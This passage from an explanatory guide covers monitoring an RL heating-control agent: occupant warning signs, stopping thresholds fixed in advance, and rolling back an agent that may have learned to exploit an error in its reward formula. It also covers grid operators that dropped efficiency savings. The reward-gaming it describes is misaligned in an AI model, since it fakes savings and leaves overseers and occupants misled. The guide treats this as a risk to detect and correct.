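Other signs come from the people in the building. Desk fans may appear near rooms that the wall thermostats record as cool. A sudden drop in complaints could mean people are comfortable or they've stopped expecting a reply, so the owner should ask some of them directly. Frequent manual changes to the temperature settings are another warning, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* notes that occupants may also make them when a heated floor is slow to respond.

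The owner should decide before launch when she will stop using the reward. She might stop if the old controller's use differs from the baseline by more than 50 kWh on average over ten days, or if the desk loggers run 1 °C warmer than usual relative to the wall thermostats for two weeks. She should also stop if anyone finds an easy way to manipulate the reading and she can't prevent it. If she waits to decide until a problem appears, a year of impressive savings will tempt her to explain it away.

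Stopping means returning the building to its old controller and pausing the agent's training. The agent may already have learned to exploit the error in the reward formula, so besides correcting the formula, the owner should either restore a version of the agent saved before the problem began or retrain the agent without the false results. If she can't tell when the problem began, she should start again from the version first installed in the building.

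Sometimes nobody can repair the indicator at a reasonable cost. Two US grid operators, PJM and MISO, have decided to stop accepting energy-efficiency savings in their capacity markets, which pay for electricity supply or reduced demand to be available in future. Mondaq's *What Regulators Can't See* reports that FERC approved the decisions in 2024 and 2025. The article warns that the operators may find it harder to meet rising demand, because the markets will stop paying for genuine savings as well as doubtful ones.
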